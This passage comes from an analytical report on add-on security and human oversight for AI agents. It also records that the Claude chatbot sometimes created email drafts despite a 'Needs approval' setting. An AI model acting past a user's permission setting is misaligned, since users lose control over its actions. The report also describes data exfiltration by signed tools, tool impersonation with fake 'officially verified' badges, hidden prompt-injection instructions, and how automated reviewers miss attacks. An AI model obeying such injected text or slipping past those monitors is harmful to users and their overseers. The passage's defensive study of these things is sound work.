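In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a signed tool for reading scanned documents. In a session that mixed personnel, board, finance and public records, the tool kept items from earlier calls and hid them in a later request to a service it was allowed to contact. It passed the signature check and leaked data in all three trials. They also ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts where a tool can send data. The defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed the hidden items in all seven configurations.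 Each configuration had only three trials, but this matters less than it would in a study of people because a program that leaks by design does so each time.

The researchers then generated 91 variants of the attack. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address. A dishonest publisher can therefore still steal data through a signed add-on with restricted destinations, if the publisher or an accomplice can read what arrives at a permitted address.

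Signing each add-on also proves little about combinations, such as the weather server and the mailbox. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls this the composition problem.

A remote server is harder still to check, because the user never receives a package to hash. The host can confirm that it has reached the right web address, but Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a malicious server can also have a valid certificate for its own address. Some processors can partly address this by running a program in a sealed area of the chip and issuing a signed statement of exactly which code is running there. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, describes cMCP, an open-source project that puts a checkpoint for tool calls inside such an area and produces a record that outsiders can verify.

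Siddique acknowledges that the statement doesn't show that the checkpoint's rules are good, and that researchers have extracted the signing keys from fully patched machines with equipment costing under $1,000, though they needed physical access. cMCP also covers only the checkpoint so far. Until it is extended to the tool server, which Siddique leaves to future work, it offers no evidence of what a remote weather service does with a location.

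### Names and sign-ins in MCP

The official MCP Registry verifies that publishers control the names they use. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers, someone who signs in as "alice" on GitHub can publish io.github.alice/weather-server, but can't publish under another person's account. To use a name beginning with com.example, a publisher has to prove control of example.com by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Only owners of a GitHub organisation, and no longer its ordinary members, can publish in its name.

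These rules would have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp from using Postmark's domain, but a stranger could still open a GitHub account called "weather-official" and get a name as verified as Alice's. The registry's moderators remove malware and spam but call their policy "quite permissive" (Model Context Protocol). The registry is still a preview, and its designers intend marketplaces, rather than hosts, to use it directly (Model Context Protocol), so whether users see the verified name depends on the marketplace.

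The July 2026 specification made it harder to subvert the sign-in between hosts and servers. A host may connect to several servers, each with its own sign-in service, and a dishonest service could try to obtain a code or credential meant for another. When a response names the service that issued it, the host must now check that name before continuing. It must also store its credentials separately for each service and never use one service's credentials with another (Model Context Protocol). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six such refinements and notes that all are familiar from ordinary web sign-ins.

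The main advantage of these checks is that hosts can make them without asking the user anything. But the specification only recommends that sign-in services identify themselves, so a host may not receive a name to check. The changes also govern who gets access to an account, so they don't affect what an add-on does once the user has let it in.

### Models that pick the wrong provider

Neither change ties an individual tool to the company supposed to provide it. If two connected servers offer tools that look alike, the model has to choose between them, and a malicious publisher can write whatever name and description it likes.

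In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) asked five models to fetch a dataset and store it, using one legitimate server and one that belonged to an attacker. The table shows the share of trials in which each model used the attacker's tool. Each model had 50 trials in the condition where the attacker copied everything, and 250 in the other two conditions.

| Model | Same name, description and inputs | Different name, same description and inputs | Different name, same inputs, description claiming official approval |
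|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 18% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns differ mainly in wording such as "officially verified", which the attacker added to its tool's description. This wording made four of the five models more likely to choose the attacker's tool, so a plain-text badge can evidently mislead a model as well as a person.

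Something other than chance, such as the order of the list, probably produced the 100% figures, because a random choice between two identical tools would go wrong only half the time. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested a simple program that took the first matching tool. It was wrong in all 100 trials when the attacker's tool was listed first and in none when it was listed second. Breaking ties at random gave 52 errors in 100. An attacker may not be able to control the order, so the real risk from copying could be lower than 100%. But half of the prompts in the later study emphasised the trusted destination or the intended provider, and three models still chose wrongly every time.

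Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user what to do in the other 94% of trials with the exact copy. Asking is safer than guessing, but it leaves the decision to a user who sees two tools with the same name and description. The user can answer sensibly only if the host also shows a provider name that the attacker couldn't have copied.

Several proposals would have providers sign their tools. In *ETDI* (2025), the signature would cover each tool's name, description, inputs and permissions, and hosts would have to verify it before the user or the model sees the tool. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would also have the host remember a hash of each tool. A server that replaced a harmless description with a poisoned one, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, would then trigger an alarm. Honest updates would trigger it too, so someone would have to tell them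 apart from malicious ones. Sharif acknowledges that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned description.

MCP has not adopted either proposal. Its August roadmap prioritises agent identity, so that servers can recognise the agents calling them, but tool signing is not among its five priority areas (Model Context Protocol). Maintainers review proposals in those areas first, though they can still consider others.

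### What people do with a verified name

Web browsers have already tried showing users a website owner's verified identity. A company could pay for an extended-validation certificate, which involved days or weeks of checks on its legal existence, and browsers then displayed its legal name beside the web address. Someone on a fake PayPal page was supposed to notice that "PayPal, Inc." was missing.

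In January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019, *The Web's Identity Crisis*). Each group included millions of browsers. People submitted forms on 43.49% of visits to these sites without the name and 43.45% with it. They accepted the browser's offer to fill in a saved credit card just as often, and they stayed on the page about as long. The 95% confidence interval for form submissions ran from 0.30 percentage points fewer without the name to 0.37 more, which is good evidence that any average effect was tiny.

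One clear difference was that people who saw the name opened the panel behind it on 0.25% of visits, compared with 0.02% for the others, but they seldom did anything there. They may have been curious about the name, or they may have clicked it by accident because it was a bigger target. One of the 20 most visited sites also lost some traffic when the name disappeared, although the researchers couldn't rule out ordinary variation in browsing.

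All the sites in the experiment were genuine, with the correct address and nothing else out of place, so it did not test whether a missing name would make someone look twice at an obviously odd address. Thompson and colleagues say it might, but their surveys offer little support for this. They showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country beside the company's name. No more than 8% noticed anything strange about the country, and one of them still wrote that it "seems legit". People felt equally comfortable with every version.

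People did respond to the padlock. Among British participants who explained their answers, between 21% and 35% in each version gave the padlock or a similar sign as a reason for feeling comfortable. But the padlock means only that the browser has a secure connection to the address shown, and phishing sites can have one too. Users had learned to look for a simple symbol but wrongly took it to mean that the site was safe.

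Legal names can also confuse people who do read them. The budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", and a user who knew only Mint might have found the correct name suspicious. An add-on's publisher could easily have the same problem.

Chrome announced in August 2019 that it would drop company names, as Safari already had, and its team concluded that positive security indicators are largely ineffective (The Register (2019)). Callan (2019) objected in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* that the certificates protect consumers and that browsers should display them better. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells certificates, but better design was worth trying. Thompson and colleagues tested 14 variations on names and addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of a login page's security or identity.

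### Seals, labels and stars

Sites with a trust badge can be less trustworthy than sites without one. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without. Edelman argues that TRUSTe asked for little proof of good conduct, so the seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Akerlof's problem applies to the certificate too, because buyers can't see its quality either.

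The seal did not necessarily make any site worse. Sites certified by BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. A marketplace badge could also mark add-ons that are more or less trustworthy than average, depending on what a publisher must do to get it and whether the issuer ever revokes it. Google's "Featured" badge, for instance, did not stop an extension with a dormant backdoor from keeping its place.

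Apple's privacy labels rely on developers' own answers about what data their apps collect. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared labels with the apps' code and network traffic. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained at least one tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened. The second figure is stronger evidence, because the presence of a library doesn't prove that it collects anything.

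An accurate label also has to make sense to its readers. Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing layout led people to misread the labels. The labels were also separate from the settings that controlled an app's access, so someone who understood a label couldn't change the app's access from there.

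MCP's markers for read-only and destructive tools, which publishers also fill in, have the same weakness. According to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026), no MCP host then displayed the markers in its approval prompts, and most trusted a server simply because the user had chosen to install it. A host can still use the markers cautiously, for example by asking for an extra confirmation when a tool is marked destructive, because a dishonest publisher has no reason to apply that marker falsely.

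Popularity is the easiest signal to fake. GitHub users give projects stars, and many people treat the count as a sign of quality. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for suspicious patterns, such as accounts that did little except give stars, and identified about six million suspected fakes (*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*). Most of the projects involved were short-lived and spread phishing or malware. Among the rest, bought stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. This does little to protect users, because a malicious add-on can do its damage in the first week.

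### Checks that software enforces

Certificates work much better when the browser acts on them than when it only displays them. The browser verifies a certificate for every secure page and interrupts the user when the check fails, so nobody has to notice a missing name. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings over passive symbols for this reason.

A warning that people can dismiss only partly enforces a check. Chrome users dismissed most certificate warnings, which often resulted from a site owner's mistake. Signatures have an advantage if publishers use them correctly, because the check gives the same answer every time and a harmless package should pass. But publishers lose keys and forget to sign packages, and a host that blocked every affected package would encourage users to turn the check off.

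Metere's proposal, which his company Enclawed already ships, is an example of enforcement for MCP. Before using a server, the host fetches a signed statement and checks that the signer is on a fixed list and may vouch for data this sensitive, that the signature is valid, and that the statement applies to the server's address. The host then permits only named tools. For Gmail, it might let an agent search messages and create drafts, but it would block a request to delete everything before the request left the computer, even if a prompt injection had caused the agent to make it.

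Metere reports that the system refused every forged statement and disguised tool name in testing, but the company was testing its own product, and any signature check should at least refuse forgeries. He also says the system can't stop an accepted server from misusing the tools it has. The stricter edition blocks a server that fails the check, but the open edition only warns and continues, so its protection depends on someone reading the warning.

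### Who chooses the signers

Enforcement may only move the decision from the software to its signer. Somebody has to put Alice on the list of accepted signers, and a user who can't judge her software may be no better at judging her.

The objection succeeds if hosts let users add signers with a click, because a person who wants the weather server will accept its publisher as readily as the server itself. In Metere's *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the host instead rejects any skill whose signer isn't on its list. It locks the list before reading anything from outside, so a malicious skill can't get its signer added. Each signer may also sign skills only up to a set level of sensitivity. An employer or host maker would have to draw up such a list, and it could investigate a few hundred publishers far more thoroughly than millions of users could. It could also correct a mistake for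 everyone at once by removing a signer. Withdrawing one bad statement while keeping the signer may be harder, and Metere lists that as future work.

The list-maker needs watching as well. TRUSTe was a specialist too, and its seal was a bad sign about the sites that carried it. Siddique suggests, as one possible model and not a settled one, that a commercial authority could vouch for the signed records that cMCP produces. Similar risks arise there, because this would concentrate power and the largest company could change a shared format to suit itself. Small publishers would suffer most if getting on the list were expensive. Developers raise the same objections against app stores, and published error rates would help here too.

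Some useful checks need no list. Once a user has installed Alice's server, the host can require her signature on every update, as Android does. This doesn't make the decision to install easier, but it blocks updates from anyone who doesn't have her key.

Laypeople can also make one part of the choice well, namely which company the tool should come from. Someone who uses Postmark for email knows they want Postmark's own server, even if they know nothing about signatures. The host could match the company's name to a verified domain and prevent the model from using anyone else's tool for the job. This works only when the user has a particular company in mind.

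## Automated review and containment: tests of taking the decision off the user

Even when a host has matched a tool to the right company, an agent can use that tool for something the user never wanted. Host makers now try to prevent this without asking the user each time. Some use an automated reviewer, which is a model or classifier that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions in the user's place. Others rely on containment, which limits what an agent or add-on can reach, so that a wrong decision does less harm.

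### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented automated reviewer. Suppose that someone using it asks for the weather in New York, and a poisoned tool description makes the agent copy text from an email into the location field. Before the request goes out, Claude Code takes it through a fixed order of checks, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids this action, or requires a prompt for it, the rule usually decides.
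2. Most read-only actions, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including their inputs. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to approve a call it should block. It also removes the results that tools return, since those may contain an attacker's instructions. In this example, the classifier would receive a question about New York and a tool call containing somebody's email. It should block the call, and it can do so without judging whether the weather server is trustworthy.

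Removing so much text has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. When Anthropic put the missing text back, the classifier caught less overreach. Showing it only the tool calls reduced misses further, but also made it block actions users had plainly asked for.

The classifier also applies a narrow definition of consent. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (parallel versions of a project). Users can lift many blocks by approving the action in the chat. This is much stricter than an "Allow always" button, because they have to name specifically what makes the action dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

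When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Returning the decision to the user may be a weak point, since participants in Yan's experiment approved 46% of the overreach that a model had passed on to them.

Auto mode began as a research preview for teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and recent versions start in it on every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps, which many non-programmers use. Anthropic's published test results cover only Claude Code.

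OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. OpenAI still asks the user before letting Codex operate another app on the computer.

### How often the classifier is wrong

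Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags. In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates for the first stage alone and for both together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
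| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as much overreach. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. Vague requests should therefore be the hardest to judge. An independent stress test supports this: Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute the difference from the 17% figure to the different workload. Ordinary users may well phrase requests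 vaguely, so 17% could be too optimistic for them.

Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can make most blocks mistaken when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), then in every 100,000 actions auto mode would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be right. A person whose prompts were wrong that often would soon learn to click through them. With auto mode, most of the mistaken blocks go to the agent, which loses a little time and tries something else. Automation has this advantage even if the software's judgement is no better than a person's.

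### Harm in flagged sessions

In the only published comparison from real use, Anthropic used a model to grade flagged Claude Code sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional, so users chose their own group rather than being assigned at random. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because mistakes there do more damage. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. But if the most careful users preferred to approve actions themselves, manual approval could look safer than it is.

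Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead if the safety systems flag one method's sessions more often. Suppose that each method had 10,000 sessions and that 24 in each group ended in serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the overall rates were the same. These totals are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, so readers can't rule this out.

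When the default changed, Anthropic could easily have run a randomized trial by switching half of its users a month before the rest and comparing total harm in the two groups. Google ran a similar test when it hid company names from 1% of Chrome users.

### Outside tests

Anthropic also paid two outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. On attacks it never had access to, which are more informative, the classifier caught about half of what it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of what it had previously caught.

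In July, Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off. The models themselves therefore resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode added. Ten attempts at one scenario also provide less evidence than attempts at ten different ones, and zero successes across 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

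The same test gives better evidence for automated review in a competitor's product. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the result.

### The misses that remain

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands, while the paid testers let through far more. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected to the 11%. Auto mode encourages people to give agents more work, and Anthropic reports that teams and enterprises using it complete about 25% more code changes. But the number of dangerous commands would have to rise nearly eightfold before more of them got through than under manual review.

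That reply works well for accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through, then use it against everyone who relies on the same classifier. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. People's mistakes are less uniform, but a company can correct a classifier for everyone at once, which it can't do for users' habits.

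Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on anyone spotting an attack. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which leaves decisions about those changes with the user.

### Why "never" may not mean never

A user's own rule, such as "never delete anything", still depends on software to work out which tools delete things. Yan built a program that does this for MCP tools. A model reads each tool's name, description and input format, then labels what the tool can do, such as deleting, sending or spending. When the agent calls the tool, the program applies the user's rule for that label.

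Yan tested the program on 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. In simulations of a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share of wrongly stopped tools to 7%, and the user could still approve a dangerous action. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

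Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for everyday add-ons might be lower. But the test used honest descriptions, and a malicious publisher could write a false one. Yan concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself, which matters because someone who has chosen "never" has little reason to keep watching.

Claude Code users face a similar problem. They can tell the agent "don't push" (meaning don't upload code), and the classifier will block matching actions. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and it advises adding a deny rule to the settings for a firm guarantee. Deny rules are harder for a layperson to write than a plain instruction.

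### Limiting what an agent can reach

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox without network access and can usually reach only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If saved passwords are outside the sandbox, the agent can't steal them, even if no one recognises the attack.

The drawback of a sandbox is that useful work often needs something outside it. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox to cover common safe tasks before relying on the reviewer to keep approving exceptions. Developers can do that, but most home users would need the host to do it for them. They would also have to trust that the sandbox works, which even Willison (2026) finds hard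 to judge when a product's documentation is thin.

Another approach, user-driven access control, lets people grant access through something they would do anyway. Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed it in 2012. When someone picks a photo to send, for example, the app gets access to only that photo. The user only has to know which photo they want to send, which they can judge better than anyone else.

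Claude Cowork applies a similar idea to folders. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The user chooses a folder, and the code can reach only that folder and Claude's own settings folder on the user's computer (Anthropic). The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. But the agent can't find a document the user has misplaced elsewhere, and it can still damage files in the chosen folder. Cowork can limit the damage by making a folder read-only or preventing deletion. These limits help less if the user chooses a folder containing all their files.

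Local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine. Anthropic originally ran them inside it, but they were hard to audit there, tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and couldn't work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install. The virtual machine therefore doesn't protect a user who adds a malicious local server to Cowork, and the decision to install it matters as much as it did before.

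Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs, can help with add-ons that reach online accounts. An agent that only summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them, though without permission to send, it can't reply when the user wants it to. Least privilege also depends on the service offering a permission that narrow, which the older Gmail connector did not.

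### Keeping private data away from strangers

Read-only access to a mailbox would not have stopped the poisoned weather server, because the attack only required the agent to send the server text it had read. Preventing this means keeping private data apart from untrusted tools and content. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for users' permissions, some of which do this with information-flow control. Such a system might label the user's emails private and the weather server public, then refuse to send anything private to the server, however convincing the tool description was.

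The same rule would block some things the user wants. Someone who asked for the weather at the hotel in their booking email would get a refusal, because the name of the city came from a private message. The user could approve an exception, but that would bring back the permission prompt. Somebody also has to write exact rules for systems of this kind.

Other designs, such as the well-known CaMeL, divide the work between models. One model reads a stranger's text but can't act on it, while another plans the actions without reading the text. This makes the agent less flexible while it works. If a user says "do what my accountant asks in this email", the agent can't plan the task without knowing what the email says.

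### What proposals and products lack

Michael and Roesner identified three recurring aims in the 21 proposals. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 defined their rules with formal methods, and 12 enforced their rules predictably, without leaving the decision to a model. No proposal fully achieved all three. The count for predictable enforcement is less encouraging than it looks because it includes systems that ask the user to decide.

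Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and only six treated third-party tools as possible attackers. Three explicitly assumed the tools' providers were trustworthy. A system built on that assumption could protect users from a malicious email but not from a malicious weather server.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to decide with little explanation. In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, it used Gmail through a remote browser without asking, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser.

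The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked first. In Cowork, permission to use a folder remained active in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. Anthropic and OpenAI may have fixed some of these problems since, but outsiders can't inspect how either company's reviewer works. Codex was more open about automated review, which had a visible setting and was off by default.

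### Employers and home users

An employer can take many of these decisions away from its staff. Microsoft's Entra ID, a sign-in system for workplaces, lets an administrator stop employees from giving outside apps access to company data, or let them approve only low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers. An employee who wants anything more can send the administrator a request.

Administrators can set similar limits on agents. If a company labels its confidential files and emails with Microsoft Purview, an administrator can set Claude not to read anything with certain labels. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes this control as "best-effort", so it may sometimes fail. In Claude Code, administrators can turn auto mode off or require a prompt for particular connector tools, and calls to those tools then never go to the classifier.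 In Codex, an employer's review policy overrides the employee's own. Cowork lets administrators choose which folders and local MCP servers employees may use.

A company that decides centrally which add-ons to allow can draw on more expertise than each employee has, and it spares hundreds of people from making the same judgement. But employees have to wait for tools or do without them, and some may use personal accounts, where none of the limits apply. An administrator who approves a bad add-on also exposes the whole company at once.

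Home users have no administrator, so the host maker largely fills that role by choosing what the software allows by default. But a host maker doesn't know which services a particular person trusts or which of their files are private. It can ask, provided the question is simple and the answer lasts. For example, the first time Claude Code tries to read a file outside the project folder in auto mode, the user can block all such reads from then on, including in later sessions. Someone can answer that question sensibly without understanding code. A home user who wants a local add-on that no directory lists still has to decide whether to trust its publisher, and neither auto mode nor Cowork's virtual machine limits what the add-on does once it is running.

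## What this means for oversight that depends on human judgment

A user's approval works as a safeguard only if the same user would have refused a harmful request. To refuse one, they have to see what matters about the request, understand it, have enough time to consider it and have the authority to say no. Meeting these four conditions makes refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. A host maker can check the conditions by examining its own product, but to learn how often users refuse harmful requests, it has to present them with some in a test.

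### Installing, approving a command and approving a plan

| Condition | Installing an add-on | Approving one command | Approving a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what matters | Rarely | Sees the command, but often not its effect | Sees the intended steps, but not what the agent will read along the way |
| Understands it | May recognise the publisher | Only with technical skill or a plain explanation | Usually |
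| Has time | Yes | Not with hundreds of prompts | Yes |
| Has authority to refuse | Yes, but then goes without the tool | Yes, but the agent may find another route | Yes, and can edit the plan |
| Refuses when they should | Seldom, in one small study | 14% to 60% of the time, in two experiments | Unknown |

Time and authority do little to help someone installing an add-on unless there is something a layperson can check. A plain description of what a single command does is helpful, but few people will read hundreds of descriptions in a session.

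A plan comes closest to meeting the conditions because it is in ordinary language and the user can compare it with what they wanted before the agent acts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though nobody knows how many harmful plans they accept. Reviewing a plan also can't reveal an attack that the agent encounters later. Suppose a user approves "read my accountant's email and draft a reply", and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward bank statements to a stranger. The plan was harmless when the user approved it, so the approval protects them only if software keeps the agent to the plan and blocks the forwarding.

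### Automation bias and Green's case against human oversight

People who oversee software tend to defer to it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They make an omission error if they fail to act because the software raised no alarm, and a commission error if they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a user might ignore an odd action because the automated reviewer let it through, or install malware because a directory labelled it safe.

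Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, applied this research to 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, a rule that an agency can formally satisfy by having someone click a button. Another 14 emphasise a person's discretion to overrule the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it.

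Green concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often overriding risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant, which inflated detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

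People can be wrong both when they defer to an algorithm and when they overrule it, so how often they overrule it is a poor measure of oversight. Yet some European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. This repeats the mistake of judging users by their approval rate, because a reviewer could pass such a test by overruling the algorithm at random.

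Green also argued that ineffective oversight is itself harmful because it makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing, as long as they used their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. But a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them. Green argued that if the court distrusted the score, it should have barred judges from using it until the score improved. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a host maker doesn't trust its agent with a user's files, it should improve the agent or block its access to them, rather than rely on a prompt that people approve out of habit.

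This argument fits some add-on decisions better than others. Governments often adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, so the overseer has to check a system that is better at the task than they are. A user deciding whether to install a server is in a similar position because they can't evaluate its code. But a user who sees that an agent is about to buy a lounge pass knows better than any software whether they asked for one. The evidence on government algorithms isn't all bad either. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

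Green left open how far better design could improve oversight, but describes one promising method, in which people make a preliminary decision about the case at hand before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Yan's participants set rules before the agent began, without success, but those rules covered broad categories like "deleting" rather than individual cases. A host could try Green's method by asking users whom they expect an email to go to before showing them the agent's choice, though users would tolerate this only for rare, important messages.

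Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that human oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm. Host makers don't need such approval, but they could publish how many harmful and harmless requests ordinary users refuse. Anthropic's test provided only the figure for harmful requests, and its participants were paid developers rather than ordinary users.

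### From approving each step to interrupting

Claude Code's logs showed that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the figures, which date from when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Among people with around 750 sessions of experience, more than 40% of sessions had no manual approval, about double the share among beginners. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

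Anthropic's view that these users are still supervising the agent is plausible, but the most experienced group is unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not the user is watching for danger.

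The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the other common cases, users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped overreach, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that people catch attacks, though they are good evidence that people steer Claude.

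Users also have to interrupt the agent in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, though in early January one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. A user can stop a long programming job that goes wrong and restore the old files, but can't recall an email the agent sent in the first few seconds. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, an advantage most people lack. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

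The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These questions should help with vague requests and honest mistakes, but they protect much less against prompt injection, since a model that has accepted an attacker's instructions may not detect a problem to ask about.

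Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in selling agents that stop less often for approval, but the experiments on permission prompts support its objection. Its alternative has a similar weakness, because someone can be in a position to intervene and still never notice the problem.

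### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets conditions much like those in the table. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

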